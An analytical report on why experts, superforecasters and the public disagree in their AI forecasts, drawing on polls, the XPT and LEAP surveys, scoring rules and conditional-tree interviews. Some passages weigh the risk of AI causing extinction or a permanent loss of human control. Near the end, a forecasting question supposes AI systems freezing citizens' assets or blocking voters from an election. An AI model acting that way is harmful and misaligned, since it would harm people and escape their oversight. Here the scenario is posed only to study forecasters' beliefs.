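The newer expert surveys are even less suited to comparing countries. In LEAP's first wave, 67% of the experts lived in North America. The growth survey accepted only economists who worked for organisations in OECD countries, which are mostly rich and don't include China or India. Its policy researchers came from American think tanks, and its industry staff came from companies with a significant presence in the United States. The expert views in both surveys therefore come mostly from North America and a few allied countries.

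### Liking AI and expecting it soon

Public polls cover many more countries, but they usually measure attitudes rather than forecasts. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives results from a 2024 Ipsos poll in 32 countries. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand. The figure was 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

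This doesn't show that people in Asia expect more from AI, as the researchers from Asia seemed to in 2016, because the question included no date or level of ability. Someone who expects AI to stay a handy tool may think it has more benefits than drawbacks, while someone who expects it to become extremely powerful may think the opposite.

In LEAP, the same groups reported both their attitudes and their forecasts, and their attitudes were a poor guide to their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Yet where superforecasters had disagreed with experts about progress in the first three waves, they had usually expected less of it. They also gave a major AI-driven harm event twice the probability that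 the public did. We therefore can't use a poll about AI's benefits to infer which country expects powerful AI sooner.

Even the differences in attitude may partly come from how pollsters gather answers. Translators have to find equivalents for words such as "drawbacks", and people in some cultures are more likely to agree with a statement whatever it says. A pollster could measure the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to one version or the other. Sampling is also a problem because Ipsos polls people online. In China, Indonesia and Thailand, its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and may have gained more from technology.

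The economic growth people have lived through could affect their forecasts as well as their attitudes. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades after 1980, which multiplied output by about 17. At 2.5% a year, output only doubles over the same period. The background prior that the world usually changes slowly fits the life of an American economist much better than the life of someone from Shenzhen, which grew from a small town to a city of millions within a generation. If this explains the regional gap, researchers from Japan, where growth has been slow since the early 1990s, should give later dates than researchers from China.

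A survey could also compare researchers who studied in China and now work in California with their former classmates who stayed in China and their American-born colleagues. If early experience shapes forecasts, the emigrants' forecasts should resemble those of their classmates. If current information and colleagues matter more, their forecasts should resemble those of their American-born colleagues. But emigrants may have left because they already expected a lot from AI, so the comparison would be convincing only if it included forecasts they made before moving.

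## Do politics and values shift forecasts or only policy preferences?

People who expect similar things from AI can still want governments to respond very differently. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and the public on AI and the economy, and asked about six policies, including a government job guarantee. The median economist forecast annual economic growth of 2.5% to 2030 and labour-force participation of 61% in 2030. The median member of the public forecast 2.4% and 62%. Yet 57.1% of the public supported the job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists.

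### Similar forecasts, different policies

The programme would offer a federally funded job with benefits, paying at least $15 an hour, to every adult who wants one. A value-added tax (VAT) of 0.5% would pay for it. Respondents forecast how much each policy on its own would change growth and participation, then said whether the United States should adopt it. The table gives the median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points, with economists first and the public second.

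| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.5, +0.9 | 71.8%, 78.5% |
| Higher unemployment benefits for displaced workers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 62.3%, 64.0% |
| Federal AI programme costing $120 billion a year | +0.3, +0.3 | 0, 0 | 55.8%, 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0, 0 | −2, −1 | 37.4%, 47.9% |
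| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 30.5%, 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 0, +0.1 | +1, +2 | 13.7%, 57.1% |

Neither group's support for the policies follows from these forecasts. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but they supported it least. Most of them backed higher unemployment benefits, which they expected to change neither outcome. On the electricity tax, the two groups gave identical forecasts but were 25 points apart in support.

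Values are an obvious explanation. One person may think that society owes work to anyone who wants it, and another that the government shouldn't create jobs nobody would otherwise pay for. But growth and participation are only two of a policy's effects, and the groups may also have different forecasts for effects the survey didn't cover. Economists who opposed the job guarantee, for example, forecast "make-work" that would draw people away from more productive jobs. But if they had expected large losses from this, their median forecast for the effect on growth should have been below zero.

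They may also have expected the programme to cost more than its tax would raise. In the survey, a 0.7% VAT pays for the $120 billion AI programme, so a 0.5% VAT should raise about $86 billion. A full-time job at $15 an hour pays about $31,000 a year, so the tax would fund roughly 2.7 million jobs, before benefits, materials and supervision. One percentage point of participation is about 2.76 million people. If everyone who joined the labour force took a guaranteed job, the tax would roughly cover wages for the economists' one-point rise but only half the wages for the public's two-point rise. People already unemployed or badly paid could also apply, adding to the cost. Someone who did this sum might oppose the programme because of its cost, while caring about the unemployed as much as its supporters do.

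The published medians can't separate these explanations. In a follow-up survey, researchers could ask all respondents to assume that the jobs produce useful work and that the tax covers the cost. Any remaining gap would measure differences in values better than the current 43-point gap does.

### Party and worry about AI

The job guarantee shows that policy preferences can differ when forecasts don't, but politics could still affect forecasts. In American polls, the link between party and worry about AI has changed direction within a few years. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025, Pew Research Center found almost no difference. The overall share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has changed little since then, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year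 later (Pew Research Center, 2026).

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) also found the parties close together in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults on how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a large gap in a September 2026 poll, this time with Democrats more worried.

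| Date | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 51% | Pew Research Center |
| October 2025 | AI will be very or extremely risky for society | 47.0% | 48.7% | Eom and colleagues |
| October 2025 | AI will be very or extremely beneficial for society | 29.0% | 27.1% | Eom and colleagues |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | YouGov |

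These polls use different questions, and Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, so part of the change may come from the method. Two questions that Pew worded identically in 2024 and 2026 are better evidence. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that by February 2026 the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Distrust of companies that develop and use AI was almost equal between the parties in 2024, but by 2026 it was 12 points higher among Democrats.

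A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between those two polls. The Washington Times (2026) also connects the new administration's support for AI with a growing party split over AI companies, which Republicans and Democrats had viewed about equally in 2024. People's basic values rarely change this quickly, so Americans are probably responding to who governs and what their party's leaders say about AI. But many forecasts of harm depend partly on confidence in regulators. Someone who expects regulators to fail has reason to think an AI disaster is more likely, so politics could affect forecasts even if everyone answers honestly.

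Even the largest of these gaps, 53% to 29%, accounts for only about 6% of the variance in who calls the risks very serious, assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, age mattered more than party. There, 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 expected AI to be very or extremely risky, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 or over. Independents don't always fall between the parties. In April 2026, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one (Fox News, 2026).

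These questions, like the international polls about AI's benefits and drawbacks, measure attitudes rather than eliciting a probability or a date. Questions about jobs come closer to a forecast. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. Gallup's article compares the parties only on whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, as 35% of Republicans and 27% of all adults did. The majorities expecting job losses are so large that they must include many members of both parties.

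### Do people believe their partisan answers?

Democrats and Republicans may answer a poll question differently even when they share the same belief, because some people may choose the answer that supports their side over the one they think is likely. Political scientists call this expressive responding. Experiments on other political subjects have tested for it by paying randomly chosen respondents for correct answers. If Democrats and Republicans really believe different things, payment should do little to narrow the gap, since each will give the answer they think is right.

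In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues asked questions whose true answers flatter one party, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 60%. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" brought the total reduction to about 80%. Apparently, some partisans had been giving answers they didn't believe, while others had no real belief and chose whichever answer suited their party. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that rewards for accuracy also reduced partisan differences in people's reports about the economy.

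If payment had the same effect on YouGov's 24-point gap, 5 to 10 points would remain. But researchers can't pay people for correctly answering whether a risk is "very serious", because that question has no correct answer. The payment experiments also asked about past events, which researchers could check immediately, and paid respondents may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A better test for AI would pay people for accurate forecasts that can be checked soon, such as the unemployment rate a year later, and compare their answers with those of an unpaid group.

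### Researchers' politics in other fields

None of the expert results on AI described so far is broken down by the forecasters' politics, so the best available comparisons come from other subjects. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (George Borjas and Nate Breznau, 2024) uses data from an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Their 1,253 statistical models produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

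Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones. The teams also scored each other's methods without seeing the results, and teams with the strongest views in either direction received lower scores. This could happen without anyone inventing data, because a researcher makes many defensible choices about which countries, years and variables to include, and those choices can add up to a result the researcher likes.

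Forecasters have similar freedom when they choose a framework. Someone suspicious of technology companies may find the comparison with extinct mammals more natural, while someone who distrusts regulators may think of past panics about new technology. If politics influences forecasts in this way, the resulting disagreement will look like one about frameworks.

The same project also suggests that this effect is modest. When its organisers first published the results in 2022, they concluded that researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what they found, and more than 95% of the variance in the estimates remained unexplained. The effect can still be real, because the average estimates of two camps can differ by much less than the estimates within each camp. The researchers' views also weren't assigned at random. Some may have favoured immigration because they had read evidence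 that its effects are good, and the same reading could have shaped their models.

In *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. For each statement, they randomly assigned respondents to see the name of a mainstream economist, the name of a less mainstream one, or no name. Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of the respondents had said that one should judge a statement only by its content.

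Removing the name lowered agreement even more, by about a third of a standard deviation. Ideology doesn't easily explain this, because an anonymous statement isn't tied to any school of thought. Many respondents may have deferred to famous names. Deference could affect AI forecasts too, for example if people accept a claim from a respected academic that they would reject from an AI company's chief executive. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because these economists were rating opinions rather than estimating numbers or predicting outcomes that could later be checked.

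### Values inside the definition

Values can also affect a forecast by changing what counts as the event being forecast. Suppose two people agree that there is a 3% chance of AI killing everyone by 2100, and a separate 10% chance that people will live in comfort but permanently lose all say over their future. If one thinks comfort is what matters and the other thinks self-government is essential to humanity's prospects, the first will put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 3% and the second at 13%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of more than four, although they agree on how likely each outcome is.

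"Extremely bad outcome" is even more open to interpretation. AI Impacts has asked researchers to divide 100% probability among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and gives human extinction only as an example of the worst. Researchers might disagree about whether a permanent world dictatorship also counts. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, has the same problem.

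Organisers can remove most of this variation by asking about observable events. The definition in the 2023 debate was based on extinction, world output and population size. Under that definition, both people in the example would say 3%, since a comfortable population would be neither tiny nor poor. But the question would leave out the outcome that worries one of them most. Asking separately about extinction and loss of control would cover both outcomes and let each person judge how bad they are.

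### When one error seems worse than the other

Even an exact definition can't stop forecasters from leaning towards the error they fear less. To see how large the distortion can be, let *p* be the probability that someone believes and *r* the one they report. Suppose they feel a cost that grows with the square of the error, and that missing a disaster feels *w* times as bad as an equally large false alarm. The cost they expect is

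*w* × *p* × (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*) × *r*²

which is lowest when

*r* = *w* × *p* / (*w* × *p* + 1 − *p*)

If *w* is 1, the best report is the honest one. Suppose two invented forecasters, D and E, both believe that the probability of catastrophe is 5%. D thinks a missed disaster is ten times as bad as a false alarm and reports 34%. E thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed disaster and reports 0.5%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 66, even though they agree on the facts.

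D can act on that fear without changing the probability. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth taking if the loss is more than 1% likely. At 5%, D can support it without exaggerating the risk. If E thinks the precaution would cost $10 billion, E can oppose it and still report 5%.

Unequal fear of errors may have widened the gap between 20% and 0.12% in the 2023 debate, but it is very unlikely to have created most of it. If both groups had privately held the same belief, the concerned group's *w* would have to be about 200 times the skeptics' to produce that gap. The groups also disagreed about questions where neither error is a missed disaster, such as how likely very fast economic growth is. The podcast debates about existential risk also rarely stemmed from moral premises.

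### Why honest scoring works badly for 2100

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is a penalty equal to (*r* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes *p* and reports *r* should expect a penalty of

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

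The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the report is honest. D's expected penalty is 0.048 for reporting 5% and 0.132 for reporting 34%. With $100 at stake, D should expect to lose about $8.40 by exaggerating.

The rule works only if D cares more about that money than about whatever D hopes to gain from reporting a higher number. Someone who thinks an alarming forecast could persuade a government to act may be willing to give up $8.40.

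At low probabilities, the Brier score also penalizes understatement much less than exaggeration. By reporting 0.5% instead of 5%, E should expect to lose only 20 cents, about a fortieth of D's loss. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports 1% should expect to lose less than a cent, so a good Brier record is weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. The logarithmic rule, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to measure the value of information, penalizes errors at small probabilities more heavily. Under that rule, D's expected loss is only about three and a half times E's.

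Even a well-designed scoring rule gives forecasters little incentive to report honestly on outcomes in 2100. Most of today's forecasters will be dead by then, and those who care about their heirs will still discount a payment so far away. At 5% a year, losing $8.40 in 2100 is equivalent to losing about 23 cents in 2026. Nobody can collect after human extinction, either. If the forecaster receives 1 − *r*² when humanity survives and nothing otherwise, the most profitable report is a zero probability of extinction, whatever the forecaster believes.

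A reputation for accuracy can't make up for this, because the question has only one outcome. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 5% will have given survival only 1.4 times the probability that a forecaster who said 34% gave it. Weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain soon find out, because they can compare their forecasts with the weather on hundreds of days.

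Shorter-term questions solve the problem only if organisers reward accuracy on them. Karger and colleagues paid people for their time and promised prizes for the most insightful written explanations, $500 each for experts and superforecasters and $100 for members of the public. Such prizes encourage careful thought, but someone whose forecasts lean towards alarm or reassurance can still write an excellent explanation.

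## Do the gaps shrink as evidence arrives?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but relevant evidence arrives every month. How that evidence affects a disagreement depends on the source of the disagreement. Suppose two people both think that powerful AI, if it arrives by 2035, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks it is 80% likely to arrive by then and the other 10%, so their forecasts of such a catastrophe are 8% and 1%. If powerful AI does arrive by 2035, both forecasts rise to 10% and the gap closes.

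By contrast, the invented forecasters A and B would remain a hundredfold apart if powerful AI arrived. They agreed on how likely that was but differed on the risk that follows, so its arrival would raise both forecasts by the same factor.

People who share a model but differ on an input should converge once they can observe that input, while people with different frameworks may all update and remain as far apart as before. Something like the second case happened in November 2026. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected human and organisational change to determine the pace.

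### Economists at one month and at two years

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, built a statistical test on similar reasoning. Each month the firm Consensus Economics asks an average of 26 professional forecasters to predict US GDP growth and inflation for the current and next calendar years. For each year from 1991 to 2008, this produced 24 rounds of forecasts, from 24 months before the year ended to one month before.

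Forecasters may disagree because they have different information about the economy today or different beliefs about the rate to which growth eventually returns. Information about today becomes less useful the further ahead they forecast. In Patton and Timmermann's main estimates for GDP growth, a disturbance keeps 89% of its strength from one month to the next. Two forecasters whose readings of current growth differ by one point should then differ by 0.7 points about growth three months later, but by only 0.06 points about growth two years later. If information were the only source of disagreement, forecasts of the distant future would be nearly identical. Different beliefs about the long-run growth rate cause more disagreement at longer horizons, because forecasters rely on those beliefs more as current data become less useful.

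The table gives the average spread between forecasters, measured as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Months before the end of the year | GDP growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Forecasts differed most at the two-year horizon, so Patton and Timmermann conclude that different priors or models matter more than different information. Their model of GDP forecasts fits almost as well when it assumes that all forecasters have the same information, but it fits badly at all but the shortest horizons when it assumes that they share the same long-run belief. Optimists also tended to stay optimistic. Among forecasts made more than a year ahead, someone in the most optimistic third on growth had a 66% chance of being in that third again the following year, twice what it would be if the rankings were random.

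These forecasters' predictions of each year's growth converged as the year went by, but their predictions for the next year started about as far apart as before. After 18 years, their underlying beliefs showed no sign of converging. Agreement on a question that is about to close is therefore poor evidence that people's priors have converged.

The test can't separate priors from frameworks. A forecaster may expect higher normal growth because they use a different equation or because their data series starts in a decade of stronger growth. The model also fits inflation poorly. Forecasts of inflation a few months ahead differed more than either source of disagreement could explain.

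The test is even harder to apply to AI, because AI progress has no normal level to return to. Suppose two people share a model in which the length of task AI can complete doubles at regular intervals, but one expects it to double every four months and the other every eight. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.8 after one year and 64 after four. This difference in one input produces a gap that grows with the forecast horizon, as different priors did among the economists.

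LEAP's forecasts vary more for later years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* report (2025), the middle half of experts expected AI to use between 3% and 6.4% of American electricity in 2027, and between 8% and 19.7% in 2040. This wider spread fits either explanation. Checking the gap again after data come in is more useful, because a year or so of measurements should settle a disagreement about doubling times between people who share a model.

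### Where the 2022 forecasters went wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 XPT tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three of these measures use benchmarks. MATH consists of math competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

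| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

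The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the analysis included all 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, so a strong link is unlikely. The analysis could easily have missed a weak link, because 38 questions give only a noisy measure of each participant's skill, and many of them had nothing to do with AI.

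### Nine months on the same panel

LEAP can repeat its questions to track how the same people's forecasts change. In the summer of 2025, panelists assigned probabilities totaling 100% to six levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and compared the average expected level in the two surveys among people who answered both.

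| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The public hardly moved, so its distance from the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64, and its distance from the experts also grew.

We would expect this if experts and superforecasters had similar models and the superforecasters had assumed slower progress in 2025. The public may have followed the news less closely or given it less weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute had published the first round of answers in November 2025, so some panelists may instead have moved towards a group they had read about. Nobody will score this question either, because the organisers consider it inherently subjective.

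Individuals moved more than the averages suggest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of this movement was probably noise, since so much of it went in each direction. The experts' forecasts also clustered somewhat, as the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

On narrower questions, results have quickly exceeded the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the measure is crude.

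Something similar happened in the spring. When the survey opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success would take a person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

If forecasters learned fully from their mistakes, their later errors should fall on both sides of the truth. Errors that keep falling on the same side suggest that people hold their priors too firmly, which means that their *k* is too large in the revision formula given at the start. This is only a suspicion, because the organisers chose which results to highlight, and a full count of LEAP's questions might show a different pattern.

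### A Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP's most striking miss so far concerns mathematics. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven prize problems.

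Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). OpenAI had already released a solution in September to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

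The experts' median looks low even without hindsight. Mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. If solutions continued at that rate and AI contributed to every one, the chance of at least one would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures almost match the experts' medians, which implies that AI would speed mathematics up only a little before 2030.

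We can use the proof to help compare individual forecasters, but not to judge which profession forecasts best, because experts of every kind, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. For 2030, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts gave a probability of at least 50%, at least five times the 10% or less given by the lowest quarter.

Many of the low forecasters thought these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, which AI based on language models couldn't produce without an entirely new architecture. Many of the high forecasters thought gradual improvements would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and help from human mathematicians. Events have supported the high forecasters on this point. Someone who believed language models were incapable of such work now has to revise that belief as well as their forecast. They could still argue that mathematics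 is special because a computer can check the answers, and keep their doubts about other kinds of work.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities had another reason that had little to do with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider a solution. LEAP's question depends on credible reports from the institute that a solution exists, which could come sooner than a prize. But if the institute stays silent until its own process begins, the official answer for 2027 will be "no". A panelist who gave 3% for that date may have been forecasting how long the institute would take to report a solution.

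According to Murphy and colleagues, the question also defines AI help as "substantial" if a majority of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that it probably could not have been produced without AI. The details in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) favour a "yes", but the mathematicians would still have to use their judgement. By his own account, Alpöge steered the search, beginning in an easier mathematical setting, and Claude made an essential suggestion near the end.

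A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result after peer review. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify, because Alpöge contributed to it, whatever LEAP decides about its own question.

### Evidence about outcomes nobody has seen

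Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The answer depends on how much more likely such a proof is in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that isn't. Suppose everyone agrees that it is twice as likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, the skeptics' median in the 2023 debate, should then move to 0.24%, and someone at 20%, the concerned median, should move to 33%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 33. The evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe to bring the skeptic to 20%.

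Surprises about AI's abilities are unlikely to be that strong. Both groups already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so making it certain would raise either group's forecast by only about a tenth. Earlier arrival could raise the forecasts more, because it would leave less time to prepare. The median LEAP expert thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. But even multiplying the skeptics' forecast by five would raise it to only 0.6%.

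The fact that everyone underestimated AI progress doesn't by itself show that the high-risk camp is right about extinction. That dispute is mostly about whether people can control very capable AI and whether a failure would kill everyone. The benchmarks measured how fast AI improved, and a mathematics score is weak evidence on either question. The people who worried most were also surprised, though less so. If their case depended on a particular pace, they also have to work out what faster progress implies, which may include better tools for making AI safe.

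Forecasts of economic growth have a similar problem. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth up to 2030, so an economist who now raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% should raise their growth forecast by less than half a point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was discussing driverless taxis, which have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another. Someone who shares this view can accept every new AI result in mathematics and still expect ordinary economic growth.

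Growth forecasts will eventually be tested directly, though. If AI matches the survey's description of rapid progress, official statistics over the next few years will show whether growth stays near 3%, which is what the economists and their critics dispute. No similar test can settle the argument about extinction, because surviving the first decade with powerful AI is consistent with both a 0.12% risk and a 20% risk.

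### How much a short-run record is worth

In the XPT, experts gave the four AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. This is some of the only hard evidence available on whose view of AI in 2100 to trust, and it concerns AI itself. The results also remove part of the argument for any long-run forecast that depended on slow progress.

How much the record counts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, we could multiply their probabilities, and the combined outcome would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected. In that case, they count as little more than one result, which is about three times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

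Choosing between a factor of three and a factor of 65 affects the average forecast less than the size of either factor suggests. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would average these to 1.7%. Multiplying the experts' weight by three raises the average to 2.3%, and multiplying it by 65 raises it to 3.0%. Both increases assume that being right about benchmarks makes a group equally credible about extinction.

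There are good reasons to doubt that. The experts may have done better on AI because they generally expect technology to advance, a tendency that also misled them about hydrogen. Accuracy across all the questions was not clearly related to views on long-term risk. Forecasting a few months ahead may also require different skills from forecasting decades ahead. In Patton and Timmermann's model of inflation forecasts, someone looking three months ahead gives 95% of the weight to recent data and only 5% to a belief about the long run. A good record at three months is therefore evidence of skill with data, but it hardly tests the long-run belief, which matters most for 2100.

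The evidence suggests that both groups should widen the range of AI progress they consider possible, and that neither has shown its forecasts for 2100 deserve much trust. It doesn't make the superforecasters more credible, because their record is also short-term and, on AI, was worse than the experts'.

Questions with answers due in 2030 will test a longer horizon. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be nine times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters', but a "no" would be only 1.09 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast as on the experts', so the superforecasters would gain almost no credibility from being right.

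## Which ways of asking can tell the sources apart?

Researchers can learn more about why forecasters disagree before 2030 by holding one possible source of disagreement fixed and checking whether people still give different answers. The table compares nine methods, starting with three explained in earlier sections.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
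| Scenario forecasts | AI's abilities | Whether people disagree about pace or effects | People fill in the scenario differently |
| Premise-by-premise questions | The list of premises | Which inputs drive a gap | The list may not match how someone thinks |
| Cruxes | A shared list of events | Which evidence should narrow a gap | People may not update as they predict |
| Conditional trees | The final question | Which events each person thinks matter | Slow, and ratings can be unstable |
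| Reciprocal scoring | The group whose forecasts people predict | Whether each side understands the other | Rewards agreement, even on a shared mistake |
| Hypothetical vignettes | One change and its cause | The mechanism people have in mind | Wording can suggest a mechanism |
| Randomised information | On average, everything except one fact | Whether an input contributes to a gap | People may already know or distrust the fact |
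| Bias, information and noise model | Questions with known answers | Why one group is more accurate | Needs many resolved questions |
| Belief and plausibility | The event | How much people think they don't know | Nobody can check the numbers |

### Conditional trees

In the 2023 debate, people rated cruxes from a common list. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead individually interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, and asked which events would change their minds.

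Each interview began with the interviewee's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. That event became the first branch of the tree. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had happened.

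Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast, so a separate team rewrote them. One interviewee suggested a "warning shot" in which AI prevents many people from controlling some important part of their lives. In the final version, AI systems in one country would have to do something specific by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

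The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six randomly selected questions. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, the measure used in the 2023 debate for how much someone expects to learn from an answer.

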